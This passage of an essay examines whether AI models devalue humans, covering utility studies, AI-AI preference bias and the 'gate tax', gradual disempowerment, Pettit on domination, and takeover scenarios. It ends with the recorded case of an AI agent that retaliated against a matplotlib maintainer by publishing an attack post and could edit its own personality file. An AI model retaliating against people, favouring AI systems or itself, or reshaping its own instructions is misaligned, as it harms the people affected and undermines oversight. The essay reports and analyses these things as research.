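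Two works from 2026 raise doubts about what such utilities measure. One, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models produce better work when an outcome they supposedly prefer depends on it, and found that they did not. A larger gap in utility between two outcomes did not make the work for the preferred one more likely to win a comparison (slope 0.0040, 95 per cent interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. The models may already have been doing their best, or may not have treated the stakes as real. Still, if a stated preference for saving lives doesn't affect what a model does, a stated preference for its own wellbeing may not either.

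*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked models about flights, flats and hotel rooms, and found that no single set of dollar values could account for their answers to different types of question. The models were estimating a customer's preferences rather than stating their own, so this doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But it suggests that answers can be consistent within one question format and still disagree with answers in another.

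It is also uncertain whose values the utilities describe. Mazeika and colleagues think that models have value systems of their own, and found that they could predict the utilities from a model's internal activity. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models as such have no autonomous goals. One of Mazeika and colleagues' own experiments weakens their case. They had a Llama model answer as various American politicians and calculated utilities for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The method therefore finds orderly values in characters that a model is only playing. GPT-4o's preference for itself might also belong to a character, the self-interested AI of science fiction.

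Even taken at face value, the results don't fit the strong form. Americans and Japanese people fall equally short of a machine's speed, as do Christians and atheists, so a model that ranked people by machine-like standards would have no reason to value one group above another. Such a model should also put AI systems above people in general, but GPT-4o put them above only some people. The results look more like a mixture of prejudices about human groups and some favouritism towards AI. The favouritism deserves attention, but it may have nothing to do with people's failings. Training can also change such preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

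A direct test would describe two patients who are equally ill and would benefit equally from treatment, but who differ in one machine-like trait, such as how fast they type or how often they contradict themselves. Researchers would ask the model whom to treat first, allowing it to answer that it has no preference, and then have it allocate beds in a simulated hospital to check whether its actions match its answers. They should also give the same cases to people. If both the model and people favour the fast typist, the model has probably learned from people to look down on those who seem less competent. If the model favours the fast typist much more often than people do, that would support the strong form.

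## How unfavourable judgement could turn into domination

A hospital's model that favoured fast typists could harm slow typists only if the hospital let it allocate beds. People may give a system that kind of power one decision at a time, so it would not need to seize it.

Laurito and colleagues found that language models tend to choose items described by other models, and they outline two ways this preference could do large-scale harm. In one, models remain assistants and people pay for their help. In the other, models trade for themselves and people can't pay to take part.

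### Paying to be read by a machine

In the first scenario, companies and institutions use language models to sort through many applications, papers and offers, and the models favour those that another model helped to write. Anyone who wants an equal chance then needs a model's help, and the price of that help is the gate tax. People who can't or won't pay lose opportunities, and those who pay are also worse off because they spend the money only to avoid discrimination.

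Suppose that 100 equally good applicants compete for 20 interviews. If they all write their own letters, each has a 20 per cent chance. Now 50 of them buy a model's help, which makes them 1.5 times as likely to be picked as the rest. If *x* is the chance for someone without a model:

50*x* + 50 × 1.5*x* = 20

This gives *x* = 0.16, so the chance is 16 per cent without a model and 24 per cent with one. Once all 100 have bought help, everyone's chance is back to 20 per cent, so they have paid for no advantage. But if one applicant stopped paying, their chance would fall to about 13 per cent.

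The fee may be small. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that prices were falling and that open-source models cost 90 per cent less than closed ones of the same intelligence. But a cheap model may not help as much. In the product experiment, GPT-4's descriptions were chosen much more often than those of the weaker GPT-3.5. If that pattern holds, the fee is the price of whichever model is currently best.

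Lack of knowledge can be a barrier as well as lack of money. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) describes a divide between power users, who build software and companies with the newest models, and the average American, who mostly uses AI as a smarter search bar. An applicant in the second group may not know that a machine will read her letter. Laurito and colleagues write that if the models are partly reacting to signs of class or nationality, the bias could be strongest against the people least able to pay to avoid it.

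### A market closed to people

In Laurito and colleagues' second scenario, which they call speculative, only autonomous agents and firms with their own closed models have access to the best text generation. The plumber whose replies always came third could not solve her problem by letting software answer for her. Agents that prefer model-written offers would then do more and more of their business with one another.

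Human sellers who lose work early could lose more later, because they have less capital to invest and because agents that mostly deal with one another form networks that outsiders find hard to enter. The bias could also be self-fulfilling. If human suppliers can't afford equipment and training, their work will get worse, and even an unbiased agent would then have a reason to avoid them.

The economist Gary Becker argued that such discrimination should die out. An employer who turns away good workers out of prejudice pays more for the same output, so under perfect competition an unprejudiced rival can undercut him. Laurito and colleagues reply that bias can persist in later economic models, which allow for market frictions and people's limited ability to reason. Becker's mechanism also needs unbiased rivals, and there may be none if every large firm relies on a few AI models with the same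 bias. The mechanism probably works better for purchases than for hiring, because a firm can find out that it overpaid for pipes but never sees how well rejected applicants would have done.

The market for models currently looks open. Demirer and colleagues report rapid growth in the number of models and of companies offering them, driven by open-source entrants. As long as that continues, people who sell to machines are more likely to face the gate tax than to be shut out entirely.

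### Five selections in a row

A moderate bias does more damage when people meet it repeatedly. Suppose a career depends on passing several selections in a row, such as for a scholarship, an internship, a first job, a promotion and a business loan. A candidate with the same chance *p* at each of *n* selections passes them all with probability *p*ⁿ. The table compares someone who writes her own applications and has a 40 per cent chance at each selection with someone who uses a model and has a 60 per cent chance.

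| Selections | Still in at 40% (%) | Still in at 60% (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 36.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 13.0 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 7.6 |

The gap grows from one and a half times to more than seven times, although the bias stays the same. A rate of 60 per cent is modest compared with the experiments, in which models chose the model-described item between 56 and 89 per cent of the time on average.

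The calculation assumes that the stages are independent. If the same model reads the same text five times and always gives the same verdict, the last four readings eliminate nobody else, and the ratio stays at 1.5. Real selections fall between these two cases, since a scholarship essay and a loan application are different texts but may go to similar models.

It also assumes the same bias in all five selections. If only two use a biased model and the other three treat both candidates alike, the ratio is 1.5² = 2.25. A human reader who dislikes machine prose at one stage could cancel the bias at another. Interviews and work samples also add information unrelated to style.

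A less obvious assumption is that the candidate without a model always competes against people who have one. Suppose instead that half the candidates start with a model, each round pairs the remaining candidates at random, and the model-written application wins 60 per cent of mixed pairs. When both candidates have a model, or neither does, each has an equal chance. After five rounds, 4.6 per cent of the candidates with a model remain, compared with 1.7 per cent of those without one, a ratio of only 2.8.

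People can also try again. Over 30 independent attempts at the whole series, someone with a 1.0 per cent chance each time has about a 27 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 91 per cent for someone with a 7.8 per cent chance. This narrows the ratio to 3.4, but most people with the lower chance would still fail every time.

Other effects would widen the gap. Laurito and colleagues cite economists who study race discrimination and argue that disadvantage in one institution reinforces it in others, sometimes across generations. A candidate who doesn't get the internship has less experience on her CV when she applies for the job, so her chance at that stage may be below 40 per cent even if the model judging her application has no bias.

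### Losing influence without anyone's ill will

Biased selection could ruin careers and still leave voters free to ban the software. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose that kind of influence too, even if no system ever tries to take it from them. (Jan Kulveit is also one of the authors of the AI–AI bias study.)

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work and thought. They think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has seen what happens without it.

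One of their examples is coffee. A customer can reliably buy a cup because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. If machines did the work, money would by default no longer go mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

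A government that relies on income tax also needs people who are healthy enough and willing to work. If it relied on taxes from AI profits instead, it would need its citizens much less and have less reason to give them a say. Even brutal regimes have so far needed farmers, clerks and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that such regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. If machines did those jobs, a regime might be able to neglect those needs and survive.

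Competition could bring this about even if hardly anybody wanted it. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that lets software decide faster. Software can be copied for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay people a minimum wage and meet safety standards for them, but few similar rules apply to machines. Once a job looks likely to disappear, fewer people train for it, which gives employers more reason to automate it.

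Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may stay rich through investments or state payments, but machines make a growing share of the decisions about what the economy produces. In the absolute case, people struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy.

Machines don't have to judge people harshly for any of this to happen. They only have to do the work better or more cheaply, and a bias against people would make the replacement come sooner. Suppose that buying agents will pay 10 per cent less for a person's work than for equally good work by a machine, and that the cost of machine work halves every year while wages stay the same. The bias brings forward the date at which the machine wins by:

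log₂(1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.15 years

That is about eight weeks, but if the cost of machine work fell by only 5 per cent a year, the same bias would bring the date forward by about two years. So a bias against people would matter most in trades where machines are improving slowly, and least where people would soon lose the work anyway.

### Whether people would still be needed

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may leave people with no obvious work to move into, because it may take over judgement as well as narrow tasks. New technology has displaced workers for centuries, and most people have ended up better off, but earlier machines took over only the narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sums were worth doing.

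An economist could answer that people can stay employed even if machines are better at everything. As long as machine time is scarce, it is most profitable to use machines where their advantage is greatest and hire people for the rest. But that guarantees only that people can find some work. Their wages could still fall below the cost of living if machines push up the price of land and energy.

Pensioners are a difficult case for the disempowerment argument. Most do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and own property, so governments evidently respond to more than their need for labour. But pensioners live alongside workers who pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves. Votes and property rights might protect people for a long time after their work stopped mattering, but nobody has tested how long that protection would last without a working population.

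People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be difficult because each institution influences the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can use the profits to sway public opinion and make protective laws harder to pass. This is a good reason to expect resistance to be hard, but factory owners also lobbied against limits on child labour and eventually lost.

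*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The assumption matters because institutions would still need people if progress stopped before machines could do most jobs. A temporary halt would only delay the process, though it might give governments time to prepare.

### Kind masters and harmless critics

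In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one party dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it uses that power. A slave with a kind master may do much as he likes, but only because his master allows it, so he has reason to flatter his master and watch the master's moods. Pettit also holds that a law can interfere with people's choices without dominating them, if they share control over it.

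A favourable judgement therefore doesn't protect someone from domination. Suppose a benefits agency's software approves every claim Ruth makes because it rates her highly. If she can't appeal and nobody overrules it, she depends on that rating as the slave depends on his master's mood. A chatbot that calls her slow and illogical may hurt her feelings, but it doesn't dominate her if it has no power over her life. Asimov's robot QT-1 has a low opinion of the two engineers but is fond of them, and it takes over their station anyway.

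This limits what we can learn from testing a system's attitudes. A model could treat fast and slow typists alike in the hospital experiment and still dominate both if the hospital gave it the final say. On Pettit's account, a right to contest automated decisions, like the one European law provides in some cases, reduces domination even if the standard remains harsh.

Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who would certainly never interfere takes away very little of it. That seems fair for someone whose character is settled, but a language model's attitudes may change with the next update, and a single line in a prompt was enough to switch GPT-4o's preference from itself to a competitor. Someone who depends on a model's good opinion therefore also depends on whoever can change that opinion by updating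 the model or writing its prompt.

Pettit also holds that only an agent, such as a person or a company, can dominate. A market in which thousands of programs separately prefer to deal with one another isn't an agent. People shut out of that market might lose most of their influence without anyone dominating them in his sense, although some later writers would call their exclusion structural domination. The difference affects the remedy, because a court can break up a company that controls who gets work, or force it to hear appeals, but can't do either to a pattern produced by many firms.

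### Compared with a sudden takeover

In a sudden takeover, one AI system or a coordinated group outmanoeuvres people and seizes control, perhaps after a jump in capability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event.

Neither route requires contempt, but biased judgement has a clearer role in the gradual route, because that route consists largely of decisions about whom to hire, buy from and lend to.

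Making every system do what its owner wants would prevent most takeovers but not gradual disempowerment, because each firm's software could do what the firm wanted while people as a whole lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this. The gradual route leaves years to change course, but the need to do so may never be obvious.

The two could also combine. A country that had let machines run its power stations and tax offices would have fewer people able to step in if a system did turn against the population.

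### An AI agent and a matplotlib maintainer

In the nearest recorded case of an AI agent penalising a person after judging him, the agent used a very small power, the ability to publish a blog post. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw like many of Moltbook's agents, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. The agent reported that the change cut the time for one operation by 36 per cent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the task was meant for human contributors.

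Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. He had also found the improvement himself and left it for newcomers to learn from, even though benchmarking it and writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too machine-dependent, so they would not have accepted it anyway.

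The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, published a 1,100-word attack on him and posted a link to it under the closed request. It summarised its case in Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), arguing that Shambaugh had got his own change accepted for a 25 per cent speedup but had closed one that gave 36 per cent. The agent attributed this to ego and insecurity, and argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. The lessons it listed included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

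In the summary, the agent compares 25% with 36% to accuse Shambaugh of hypocrisy. It doesn't complain about the quality of his work, though the comparison may look like a machine marking a person down for slower code. The percentages also come from different changes, so they can't show whether the agent or Shambaugh was the better programmer.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. In the operator's account, quoted by Shambaugh, the agent's job was to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it, with little supervision beyond short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit this file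 itself, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines were added.

Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh thinks it 75 per cent likely that the agent acted without direction, 20 per cent likely that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5 per cent likely that a person was posing as an agent. His evidence includes activity that continued day and night for 59 hours, with the attack eight hours in. That makes a human impostor unlikely, but the operator could still have sent an instruction at any time.

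The attack did some harm. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then ran a story containing quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him, and later withdrew the story. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing his own account, and says this has worked "for now". He says he was unusually well prepared, because he knew how such agents worked and had been careful about what he posted under his own name. The agent later apologised but left the attack online, and its operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack appeared.

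The case shows a penalty more clearly than any other step in the hypothesis. The agent also examined Shambaugh's record and formed, or at least expressed, a low opinion of him. But it did not hold him to a machine-like standard. It attacked him for turning it away because it was an AI, and to avoid the attack he would have had to be fairer in its view, rather than faster or more consistent. The agent may have been imitating human writing, since people often accuse one another of gatekeeping and language models are trained on many indignant blog posts by programmers.

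In Pettit's terms, the agent had some power over Shambaugh, since it could publish whatever it liked about him and he couldn't find out who was running it. It kept that power only as long as its operator kept it running and GitHub, which hosted its account, kept the account open. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and their operators liable. Such rules would help the next maintainer whether an agent attacked her for being slow, for being unfair or because its operator told it to.
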